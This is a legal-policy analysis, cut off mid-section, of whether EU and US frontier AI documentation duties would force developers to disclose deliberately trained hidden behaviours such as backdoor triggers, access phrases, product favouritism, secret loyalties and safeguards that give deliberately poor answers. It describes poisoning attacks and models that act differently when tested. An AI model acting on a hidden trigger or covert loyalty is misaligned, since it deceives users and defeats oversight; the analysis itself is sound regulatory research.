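# Whether EU and US Frontier AI Documentation Duties Would Require Disclosing Conditional Behaviours

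## What are conditional behaviours, and what do the laws make developers write down?

A conditional behaviour is something an AI model does only when a particular condition is present in its input or situation. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a topic, a type of user, or several of these at once. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have many conditional behaviours, and most are unremarkable, such as replying in French to a question in French.

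Other conditional behaviours are more worrying. A developer can train a model to act differently when a hidden trigger appears, and people who use the model normally may never come across it. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California and New York adopted rules that require developers of the most capable models to keep records, report to a public authority and publish certain documents. Those rules mostly concern large-scale harm that a model could cause. It is much less clear whether they would also reveal a deliberate hidden trigger, because that depends on the wording of each duty and on who gets to read what developers write.

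### Biases, backdoors and loyalties

A developer can install a trigger without special tools by training the model on a mix of examples, some that pair the trigger with the wanted response and others that have no trigger and an ordinary response. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which contain no line that a reviewer could read as "if this phrase, then that reply". In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) contrast this with ordinary software, where security tools can flag a changed line of code. Documentation therefore matters more for a language model than for a conventional program, because the people who trained the model may be the only ones who can describe what they put into it.

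Banerjee and Aarne distinguish several ways an attacker can make a model serve the attacker's ends. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a slant in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. This bias appears in all contexts, so an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking the model politically sensitive questions. A basic backdoor is harder to catch in testing because it stays dormant until its trigger appears. The trigger might be a readable phrase, a random string, or a contextual clue, such as signs that the model is working on US government code, and the response might be to write insecure software. The most severe is a sophisticated secret loyalty, where a model schemes on someone's behalf across many situations and needs no specific trigger. They judge that current models lack the awareness and agency for this but may acquire both in the near future.

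Banerjee and Aarne write in a footnote that a basic backdoor and a secret loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the method of installing them may be identical. Data that produces a simple bias in today's model could produce scheming in a stronger successor. If they are right, a document that describes only the training method would not distinguish a crude trigger from a secret loyalty. Describing the data might not help either. They cite recent work in which a model acquired both a trigger and the matching behaviour although neither appeared in its training data.

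A backdoor is a hidden trigger tied to a fixed response and installed by training. A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to covertly advance the interests of a particular person or body while appearing to behave normally. The person, company or state it serves is the beneficiary, usually called the "principal" in technical papers. This definition of secret loyalty is broader than Banerjee and Aarne's because it does not require autonomous scheming. The broader definition suits questions of disclosure better, because a developer's duty to document a loyalty can hardly depend on how cleverly the model acts on it.

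A secret loyalty is a conditional behaviour, even though Banerjee and Aarne define it by the absence of a specific trigger. It can appear in a model's behaviour only when the beneficiary's interests are at stake, and a model that conceals one has to behave differently when someone is likely to be checking. Because the condition is a kind of situation rather than a phrase, it is much harder to document.

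Basic backdoors already work. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took in the text during training, and users could then get round its safety guardrails. Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, so this is the attacker's own version. They also report an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models are much bigger, so the suggestion that the same number would work at any size is an extrapolation. Both examples concern poisoned public data, which an outsider can plant. A developer could put a trigger in its own model more easily, because it chooses the training data.

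### Five behaviours to test the laws on

Ordinary refusals are conditional behaviours too. A model that explains how vaccines work but declines to explain how to culture anthrax is responding to a trigger, the topic of the request. These refusals are not secret, because the user sees them and developers commonly publish the policy behind them in their terms of use or in a model specification, which states how the developer intends the model to behave. A law that made developers list every conditional behaviour would be unworkable, because almost everything a language model does depends on its input.

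The legal question concerns only behaviours that someone at the developer intended and that the developer has not disclosed. The first condition excludes accidental quirks of training and triggers planted by outsiders, though the distinction is less clear when only one or two insiders know about the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as insiders who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as business need and influence internal reviews. The second condition excludes ordinary refusals, but disclosure can be partial. A developer might announce that its model has safeguards against weapons work without saying that one of them is to give bad answers.

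Five cases cover most of the ground:

1. Concealed safeguard: the model gives deliberately weak help when it detects signs of weapons work. The answer looks like an honest attempt, and the user gets no notice that the model held back.
2. Ownership mark: a secret phrase produces a reply that proves who trained the model. The developer can try the phrase on a competitor's product if it suspects that the competitor has copied the weights.
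3. Access phrase: a secret phrase unlocks abilities that the model otherwise withholds, such as help with advanced hacking. The developer gives the phrase only to users it has chosen, perhaps a government customer.
4. Product favouritism: when a user wants advice on what to buy, the model steers that user towards the developer's own products. It presents the advice as neutral.
5. Secret loyalty: the model covertly advances the interests of one of the developer's executives, or of a state, when its work gives it an opening. The rest of the time, and under testing, it behaves like any other model.

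The ownership mark is a backdoor in the strict sense, but it may well harm nobody. The access phrase is nearly a backdoor, though it unlocks a range of abilities rather than a single fixed reply. Product favouritism is closer to the systematic bias that Banerjee and Aarne describe, and a tester who asked the model enough shopping questions would probably notice it. The concealed safeguard is meant to prevent a catastrophe, and it works better the fewer people know about it. If a single executive arranged the secret loyalty, the company itself may be among those deceived.

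Much the same training technique could produce all five behaviours, so a rule based on technique would treat the ownership mark and the secret loyalty alike. Distinguishing them requires a rule based on purpose, effect or concealment.

### The four instruments

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many systems. The lower tier requires basic documentation from providers of such models generally. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that may stem from the most capable models. The threshold for the upper tier is training that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), according to a summary of frontier AI laws last updated in July 2026 by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. The AI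 Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one voluntary way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

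In the United States, California's SB 53 as enacted (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* set identical thresholds. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

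| Instrument | Who is covered | Documents due | Who receives them | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation; for the upper tier also risk assessment, risk mitigation and incident reports | AI Office (basic documentation on request); companies that build on the model receive a separate set | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
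| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Safety and security framework; Model Report before the model goes on the EU market; incident reports | AI Office; the public receives summaries only where systemic risk makes them necessary | Compliance expected from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); more duties for large ones (over $500 million revenue) | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large: also a frontier AI framework, risk summaries in the transparency report, and summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Public: framework and transparency report. Office of Emergency Services: incidents and internal-use summaries | In force since 1 January 2026 |
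| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | As in California, with a more detailed framework and, for large developers, a disclosure statement that registers them | Public: framework and transparency report. An office in the Department of Financial Services: the rest | In force from 1 January 2027 |

A large developer publishes a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. A transparency report accompanies each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of one, that the developer deploys. The nearest EU equivalent is the Model Report, which covers a single model and goes to the AI Office before release.

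The threshold is 10^25 operations for the EU's upper tier and 10^26 for both state laws, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train is covered by the first but not the others. Under California's law, a young company with little revenue that crosses 10^26 must produce a short transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework or a summary of its risk assessments.

The instruments also differ in the kinds of harm they cover. Both state laws tie most of their documents to catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines this, in the same terms as California's law, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical,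 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The main exception is the basic part of the transparency report, which must state the model's intended uses and general restrictions whatever the risk.

The Code of Practice also covers weapons, loss of control and offensive hacking, and METR's summary lists one further item, harmful manipulation. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared these regimes up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and concluded that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. A model that quietly promotes its maker's products or a politician's interests looks more like a case of harmful manipulation than of weapons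 assistance, so someone could at least argue that the EU's list covers it. Neither state's definitions include triggers, backdoors or loyalties.

In December 2026, three of the four instruments apply, and the fourth, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect within weeks. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027 through a portal that opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, so commentary from before then describes a different text. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version moved the law closer to California's.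 Illinois has a similar statute, SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as RAISE and also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

No federal statute has displaced the state laws so far. The main attempts to override them have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of the subject matter of SB 53 and RAISE. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

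### Recorded, given to an authority, published

"Disclose" can mean recording a behaviour in a document that stays inside the company, describing it to an authority that may be bound to keep the description confidential, or publishing the description so that customers, competitors and would-be attackers can all read it. A legal duty to do one of these does not automatically include a duty to do the next, so whether a developer must disclose a behaviour depends on which act is meant.

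Under the EU instruments, developers disclose mainly to the authority. They send the Model Report to the AI Office and publish a summarised version only if, and so far as, that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The state laws require developers to publish the framework and the transparency report on their websites. The only documents developers routinely send the authority in private are incident reports and summaries of the risk from their internal use of their models, which both states exempt from public-records requests. A hidden behaviour that poses no catastrophic risk and has caused no incident has no obvious place in those documents.

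Both state laws let a developer redact its published documents where this is necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets or public safety. The developer must keep the full text for five years and describe the redaction in as much detail as the reason for it allows. A developer that would otherwise have to publish a paragraph about an ownership mark might therefore only have to keep it on file.

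How much a developer discloses is a separate question from who sees it. A developer can publish the fact that its model has an ownership mark or an access phrase without printing the phrase itself, and both will still work. Publishing even the bare fact of the concealed safeguard weakens it, because a weapons builder who learns that the model sometimes gives weak answers on purpose will stop trusting its answers. Publishing the existence of the secret loyalty would end its secrecy, even if the developer gave no details.

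## Does the EU's basic technical documentation cover a built-in trigger?

The AI Act's lower tier covers more models than any other rule in the four instruments. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models gives a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. That compute threshold is a hundredth of the upper tier's.

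Article 53 of the Act places four duties on the providers of all these models. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the official text, including amendments up to July 2026. Point (a) requires providers to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Point (b) requires separate information for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model. Point (d) requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The remaining duty, to have a copyright policy, has no bearing on triggers.

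None of these duties mentions triggers, backdoors or hidden behaviour, and no court has ruled on whether the duties cover them. The European Commission has published its interpretation of the Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative one. Any answer is therefore an interpretation of fairly general wording.

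### The technical documentation

Providers must document the model's "training and testing process" and the "results of its evaluation". Read broadly, those words cover a trigger, because teaching a model to respond to a secret phrase is part of training it, and a developer who installs an ownership mark will surely check that the phrase works, which produces a test result. But training a frontier model involves so many datasets and decisions that the duty can hardly cover them all. Annex XI, the list that accompanies point (a), is a better guide to how much detail a provider must give. The list is only a minimum, so the duty could still cover a trigger that fits none of its items, though a provider could fairly expect the list to include whatever matters most.

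Three phrases in Annex XI might cover a trigger. One refers to the tasks that the model is "intended to perform". In everyday English, those tasks would include promoting an executive's interests if someone trained the model to do so. However, the phrase is part of a general description of the model and appears next to the kinds of AI system that a company could build with it, which suggests that it refers to uses such as translation or programming.

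A better candidate is "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". In each of the five test cases, someone picked the condition and the response, had examples written and trained the model on them. That is a choice about how the finished model will act, and a language model's design consists largely of such choices. The word "rationale" supports this reading, since an authority that wanted only the technical method would not need the reasons behind it. The documentation also exists so that authorities can supervise the model, and for that purpose it is more important to know that the model favours a foreign government than to know which algorithm adjusted its weights.

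The argument that a trigger is not covered starts with the word "key", which the Act does not define. The word appears in an item about design specifications and training methods, followed by items on computing resources and energy consumption. Lawyers often interpret general wording by the text around it, and here that text concerns how the provider built the model, not what the model does in particular situations. A trigger may also be a tiny part of training, and a provider could sincerely regard something like the 250 documents in the Anthropic experiment as a detail. Annex XI also lets providers adjust the information to the model's size and risk profile, so the provider of a small, low-risk model can be brief.

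That last argument is of little use to the largest developers, whose models call for the most detail. A provider that has hidden a dangerous trigger would also struggle to justify omitting it on the ground that the model is low-risk, because the trigger is part of the model's risk profile.

A trigger probably counts as a key design choice if the authorities would misjudge the model without knowing about it. The amount of data is a poor test of importance, because very little data can change what a model does. The Code of Practice gives this reading some support, because its recitals state that the information is meant to allow the AI Office and national authorities to do their work. But a provider could respectably argue for the narrower view. The Commission could settle the matter by amending the annexes, which Article 53 empowers it to do as technology develops.

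The remaining phrase, "what the model is designed to optimise for", has two possible meanings. To an engineer, it means the score that training is meant to improve, which for a model learning from examples usually measures how well it predicts the next word. A provider could truthfully name that score, and the answer would be the same with or without a trigger. In ordinary speech, the phrase means the developer's aim. Product favouritism fits that meaning closely, because the developer has designed the model partly to increase its own sales. The two meanings coincide if the developer used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainers want, and rewarded it for recommending the company's products. The sales preference is then part of the score, so leaving it out would make the answer incomplete even for an engineer.

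Some commentary goes further than the text. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) says that Article 53 requires providers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes". That phrase does not appear in the article, and it would not naturally cover a behaviour the developer intended. The paper also compares the Annex XI documentation to a model card, a standard summary sheet that usually lists a model's known risks and failures. The part of Annex XI that applies to every provider has no item for either, so the comparison matches good practice more closely than it matches the law.

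### Fields that could hold a trigger

The Transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from a working group led by Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, turns the two annexes into a Model Documentation Form. Signatories can use the Form or their own format, but they must document at least the same information and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Form leaves out Annex XI's extra items for models with systemic risk, which the Code's safety and security chapter covers.

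Several fields in the documentation could cover a built-in trigger. "Authorities" here means the AI Office and national authorities, which receive information only when the AI Office requests it.

| Field | What the provider enters | Recommended length | Readers | Test cases it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model authenticity | Evidence of where the model comes from, if available | None given | Authorities | Ownership mark |
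| Distribution channels | How people can obtain the model, and with what level of access | None given | Authorities; downstream providers get a shorter list | Access phrase |
| Intended uses | Uses that the provider intends, or uses that it restricts | 200 words | Authorities and downstream providers | Access phrase, product favouritism |
| Design specifications of the training process | Main stages, key design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for | 400 words | Authorities | All five |
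| Decision rationale | How and why the provider made the key design choices in training | 200 words | Authorities | All five |
| How data was obtained and selected | Sources and methods, including any models that generated synthetic data | 300 words | Authorities | The training examples behind any of the five |
| Data curation methodologies | How the provider cleaned and processed the data | 300 words | Authorities and downstream providers | The training examples, in very general terms |

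The authenticity field comes closest to covering any of the test cases, because an ownership mark is evidence of the model's origin. But the Form's examples are a secure hash (a digital fingerprint of a file) and the web address of a service, and a provider who supplies either one arguably meets the requirement without mentioning the trigger phrase.

The field for intended uses covers only the uses that the provider has specified in its instructions, terms, sales materials or technical documentation, so it doesn't cover a secret purpose that appears in none of them.

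The two remaining fields cover training. The Form's sample answer, which is under 80 words, describes how a developer first trained a model to predict text and then trained it on human preferences to "align the model with human values" and make it more useful. The sample gives the purpose of a training stage as well as the technique, so a provider that left out a further, hidden purpose of its second stage would be giving an incomplete account. But the sample is so general that a provider could copy its style without mentioning a trigger. The recommended lengths for these two fields and a 100-word field on the model's own design total 700 words. These are recommendations rather than limits, but an account that short will contain only what its writer thinks important.

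In another field, the provider describes any methods it used to address identifiable biases in the training data. A provider that deliberately added a bias towards a product, and used no method to remove it, has nothing to enter there.

Article 53 also lists evaluation results, but the Form has no field for them, so a developer who tested whether a secret phrase works would have to record the outcome outside the Form. Completing the Form is not a complete defence, because the Code's objectives include a warning that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If the AI Office decided that a trigger was a key design choice, a provider could not justify omitting it just by pointing to a completed Form.

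### Is a trigger a limitation?

Downstream providers receive less information about how the developer made the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum they must receive, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, input and output formats, licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The list omits design choices, and the two fields on the Form that best fit a trigger do not go to downstream providers.

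But a provider can supply every item in Annex XII and still fail to comply with Article 53(1)(b). The information must also give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act.

Suppose a company builds an assistant for industrial chemists on a model with the concealed safeguard. A chemist asks about the toxicity of a solvent, and the model mistakes this for weapons work and gives a deliberately poor answer that looks like an honest one. The company cannot warn its customers because it does not know about the problem. This behaviour seems to be a "limitation", since the company's product gives bad answers to some chemistry questions and the reason makes no difference to the chemist. The provider might object that "limitation" means something the model is unable to do, whereas this model could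 have answered well, but that reading seems too narrow.

The access phrase fits the other half of the wording because it concerns a capability. If a company believes the model cannot help with advanced hacking, but anyone who types the phrase into the company's product can get that help, the company has misunderstood what the model can do.

Product favouritism and the secret loyalty are a little harder to classify. A model that steers shoppers towards its maker's products may be able to give neutral advice, but a company cannot build a neutral shopping adviser on it without finding and correcting the slant. That is surely a limitation for that use. A loyalty could also affect the company's own legal duties. Teichmann explains that a company building a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, has to manage that system's risks and relies on the model provider's documentation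 to do so. If the model favours applicants with ties to a particular state, the company's risk assessment will be wrong. The ownership mark is hardly a limitation, because it changes the model's answer only for someone who knows the phrase.

A provider could resist disclosing a trigger by claiming that it is a trade secret or confidential business information, since point (b), unlike point (a), applies without prejudice to the protection of both. That claim is much more convincing for the wording of an access phrase than for its existence. The provider could also rely on the Code, under which signatories hand over the relevant fields of the Form and provide anything further only when a company requests it and needs it to understand the model for its own product. Signatories normally have 14 days to answer such a request.

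Even if a company does not suspect a particular trigger, it could routinely ask every supplier whether the model has any undisclosed triggers that might affect the company's product. A signatory could refuse on grounds of confidentiality, but would find it much harder to argue that the answer was irrelevant.

### The public summary of training data

The training summary is the only document that Article 53 requires providers to publish, and it must follow the Commission's template. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers data from every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, the stages when a developer would be most likely to install a trigger.

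The provider's disclosure duties depend on who wrote the training examples. If the provider used another AI model to write a few thousand conversations in which its own model recommends the provider's products, those conversations are synthetic data. The provider ticks a box to confirm that it used synthetic data and states that the data is text. It also names the model that generated the data if that model is on the market, or gives some general information about it if it is unreleased. These disclosures don't include the purpose of the conversations or what they taught the provider's model. A provider that also uses synthetic data for ordinary training would tick the same box anyway.

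If people wrote the conversations, they belong in a final category for other sources, where the provider gives a "narrative description" of the data. This is the only place where a candid provider might disclose, for example, that contractors wrote shopping conversations that favour its products. But the provider could write only "conversations written by contractors", and the template does not clearly require more.

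The European Commission designed the summary to be general. The summary's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, and the Commission says it sought to protect the "precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Providers give the total amount of text in one of three ranges, the middle one running from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and do not have to publish the exact mix of sources. A few hundred or a few thousand training examples would be too few to show in those figures. A developer that adds a trigger after release must update the summary within six months, but only if the new data changes what the summary should contain, which a little more synthetic text probably would not do.

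Some summaries are also thin or missing. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades them for transparency and usefulness. By December 2026 its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and 46 models that seemed to need one but for which the lab could find none. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 received a C and a D+. The highest grades went mostly to smaller European projects. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complained of ambiguous language, including in providers' statements about synthetic data.

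Better summaries of training content would still not expose a trigger. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's grading method, which uses 242 checks to assess whether a provider has completed the template clearly, fully and in a usable form. Because the checks follow the template, which has no field for what the data was meant to teach, a provider could do well on them without disclosing a trigger.

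### Open models and modified copies

Article 53(2) exempts providers of models released under a free and open-source licence from the duties in points (a) and (b) if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. The European Commission adds that the licence must allow use without monetisation. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the provider of an open model trained with more than 10^25 operations must normally prepare the full documentation.

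Below that level, the provider of an exempt model only has to publish the training summary and follow a copyright policy. The European Commission justifies this partly by arguing that open models are transparent because they are open. That is sensible for most purposes, since anyone can download the model and test it, but it is a weak argument for triggers, because publishing the weights does not reveal a hidden trigger. If a developer released a mid-sized open model with a secret loyalty, Article 53 would not require the developer to describe the loyalty to anyone.

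The exemption, however, depends on publishing information on "model usage", which arguably includes a phrase that unlocks extra abilities. If so, a provider that hid the phrase would lose the exemption and have to provide the full documentation. The argument is much weaker for a loyalty, which nobody needs to know about to use the model.

Modified copies leave a similar gap. In the European Commission's view, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Installing a trigger takes far less. A reseller could therefore give an existing model a loyalty or a bias towards certain products without having to produce any documentation under Article 53. The original provider would not have to document the change either, and might never know about it. A company that did cross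 the threshold would have to document only its own changes, and the document would be so short that a trigger would be much harder to leave out as a minor detail.

### How the five cases come out

For a model outside the open-source exemption, the most plausible readings are these:

| Test case | Recorded in the technical documentation? | Given to an authority? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed safeguard | Probably, though a provider could defend a vague description | On request | No |
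| Ownership mark | Probably not | Only if the AI Office asks about it | No |
| Access phrase | Probably, but without the phrase itself | On request | No |
| Product favouritism | Yes, on the better reading | On request | No |
| Secret loyalty | Yes, on the better reading, if the company arranged it | On request | No |

The concealed safeguard is the hardest case to decide. Its developer could easily write that it trained the model to withhold help with weapons. The dispute is over whether it must add that the model does this by giving bad answers instead of refusing. That was a separate choice, made because a refusal would prompt a weapons builder to look elsewhere, so it belongs in the Form's field for such reasons. But a developer that mentioned only the withholding would have written something true, in about as much detail as the Form's sample answer.

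The wording applies most strongly to product favouritism, because it covers what the model is designed to optimise for. The argument for disclosing the secret loyalty rests mostly on its importance. Few design choices would matter more to an authority, yet a provider could describe every training stage accurately and omit the loyalty. The duty also falls on the company, so if one executive arranged the loyalty alone, the staff who write the documentation would not know about it.

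The "on request" condition restricts the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and can ask only for items from the Form that are strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. The AI Office made its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries. The AI Office can also request information that is not on the Form if it needs it. For example, it could ask whether a provider has trained any undisclosed triggers into a model, which would cover even the ownership mark. A provider that gave a false answer would risk a fine.

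## Must a frontier developer describe the behaviour in its EU Model Report?

Article 55 of the AI Act adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), they must evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and reduce its risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. None of these duties expressly requires a provider to write down how it wants the model to behave. That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, under which signatories of the safety and security chapter must include a model specification in the Model Report they give the AI Office.

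A conditional behaviour could belong in the Model Report if the developer intended it, or if it creates or reduces a systemic risk. The Code covers intention and risk in separate measures, so a behaviour outside one measure may still fall under another.

### How the developer wants the model to operate

Measure 7.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists what a signatory must say about the model itself. Point (4) requires a specification of how signatories "intend the model to operate", including:

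- (a) the principles that the model should follow;
- (b) how it should prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions;
- (c) the topics on which it should refuse instructions;
- (d) the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives before a user starts talking to it.

The chapter's glossary says that "including" introduces a minimum, so a specification can fall short even if it covers all four items.

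This wording fits a deliberate trigger better than anything in Annex XI, where a provider can argue that a trigger is too small a part of training to be a "key" design choice. Measure 7.1 concerns what the developer intends, and a developer that trains a model to respond to a trigger intends it to respond. Read literally, the opening words of point (4) cover all five test cases.

Item (b) is the most relevant to the secret loyalty. Suppose a company has trained its model to protect its chief executive, and a journalist asks the model to look for irregularities in the company's accounts. The model finds several but leaves out the one that would embarrass the executive. Whoever installed the loyalty set a priority among principles and instructions by deciding in advance that the model should put the executive's interests above the user's request, and the user doesn't know about that priority.

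Item (b) covers principles as well as instructions, and "put the executive first" is a principle. The item therefore covers a trained loyalty even if a signatory replies that the executive never instructs the model. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes instructions as directions given to the model by sources such as users, downstream developers or websites, and a trained loyalty needs no such directions.

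The phrase "different kinds of" leaves more room for argument. A developer could state that its own rules outrank the user's wishes and claim that this covers an executive's interests. But the AI Office would surely take "the developer's rules" to mean the company's policies, not an executive's private interests. The developer could not make this claim at all if the behaviour benefited a foreign state.

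Omitting the loyalty would also make the specification false, not just incomplete. If a developer writes that the model serves the user within the limits of its safety rules, but someone else's interests can override the user's, the stated ranking of whose interests come first is wrong. By comparison, a list of refusals that omits one topic is still accurate about the topics it includes.

The access phrase has a similar effect on item (c). A developer that lists advanced hacking as a refusal topic has described the model incorrectly if the model helps anyone who types a certain phrase. To correct this, the developer needs to say that there is an exception, but it need not disclose the phrase. Point (3) of the same measure supports this reading, because it calls for a description of the model versions on the market and how their safety mitigations differ. An access phrase doesn't strictly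 create a second version, because the weights are the same, but in practice the developer is supplying one model with its restrictions and another without them.

The concealed safeguard fits item (b) better than item (c), which it fits poorly because the model never refuses. Developers commonly tell their models to be honest, and a developer that also trains its model to pass off bad answers as good ones has decided that withholding dangerous information takes priority over honesty.

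Item (d) covers only behaviours that the developer produces through the system prompt. If a developer added a sentence to the prompt to make the model favour certain products, it would have to give that sentence to the AI Office. Chan argues that signatories must supply the prompts for all of their own products that use the model, not just one. That would stop a developer from submitting a neutral prompt for one product while withholding a slanted one for another. But if the developer trained the same preference into the weights, none of the prompts would reveal it.

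The Code lets signatories provide the specification through a link. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents about how their models should behave, so either could link to its own. To keep a behaviour secret from the public, a signatory would need to describe it to the AI Office in a confidential supplement. If it sent only the link, it would be telling the AI Office that the public document describes how it wants the model to operate.

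### Does a specification cover only risky behaviour?

Chan reads Measure 7.1 more narrowly than its literal wording. He argues that a specification is meant to help the AI Office judge whether a signatory's measures against systemic risk are appropriate. Developers use specifications to shape a model during training and to notice when its behaviour goes wrong. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model began to flatter users, contrary to its intended behaviour. The specification is also part of the Model Report, whose stated purpose is to inform the AI Office about the model and how the signatory assesses and reduces systemic risk.

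From this he concludes that a specification must include all intended behaviour that is significantly relevant to the model's systemic risks. It must also include any detail of a principle that could significantly affect those risks, and explain how the model should handle conflicts between principles that could do so. A limit like this is necessary in practice. OpenAI's specification contains more than 30 principles, so hundreds of pairs could conflict, and no developer could usefully write about all of them.

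The Code's recitals support him. One says that every part of the chapter should be read in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. Another says that how detailed documentation is should be proportionate to those risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) takes a similar approach to another of the Code's commitments, on who within a company is responsible for risk. Its legal analysis considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose, proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. The same methods would be the natural way to read Measure 7.1.

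The surrounding text, however, gives some support to a wider reading. Measure 7.3, for instance, covers all evaluation results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks stemming from the model", which shows that the drafters could limit a duty to matters relevant to risk when they wanted to. They included no such limit in point (4) of Measure 7.1.

Chan's test is also hard to apply to hidden behaviour in practice. The signatory decides what is relevant, and the AI Office cannot question that decision if it doesn't know the behaviour exists. Chan suggests looking for evidence of omitted intentions in advertisements, evaluations and descriptions of training data, and then asking the signatory about them. This should work for the omissions he has in mind, which come from mistakes or a lack of diligence, but a developer that wants to keep a behaviour secret is unlikely to mention it in advertisements.

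The difference between the two readings matters most for product favouritism and the ownership mark. The ownership mark, a phrase that makes a model identify its maker, does not make an attack easier or mislead the public, so it is not significantly relevant to systemic risk. Under Chan's test, the developer could omit it from the report, and the AI Office would lose little as a result.

Product favouritism is a closer case. Under the Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. Even a mediocre chatbot can recommend its maker's products, which suggests that the risk is not specific to advanced models. But an advanced model could persuade people far more effectively by tailoring its pitch to each person, and a very popular one could influence spending on a large scale. Chan's test would probably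 still exclude an ordinary commercial slant. Measure 7.1, read literally, would include it, because "recommend our own products" is a principle the developer wants the model to follow. Chan's reading is more likely to prevail because of the recital on interpretation, but the question is open.

His test is strict where a behaviour bears on systemic risk. He says a specification should resolve conflicts such as the one between "Be honest" and "Withhold dangerous information", which is the conflict behind the concealed safeguard. He also finds the principle "do not comply with requests for obtaining CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) too vague, because it leaves open whether the model may give general factual information. By the same reasoning, a principle that tells the model not to help with weapons is too vague if it leaves open whether the model will refuse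 or mislead.

### Reporting a safeguard that depends on secrecy

A developer with a concealed safeguard has a more specific duty under Measure 7.3. Its Model Report must describe "all safety mitigations implemented", how they meet the requirements of Measure 5.1, and their limitations. One example of a mitigation in Measure 5.1 is fine-tuning the model to "refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses".

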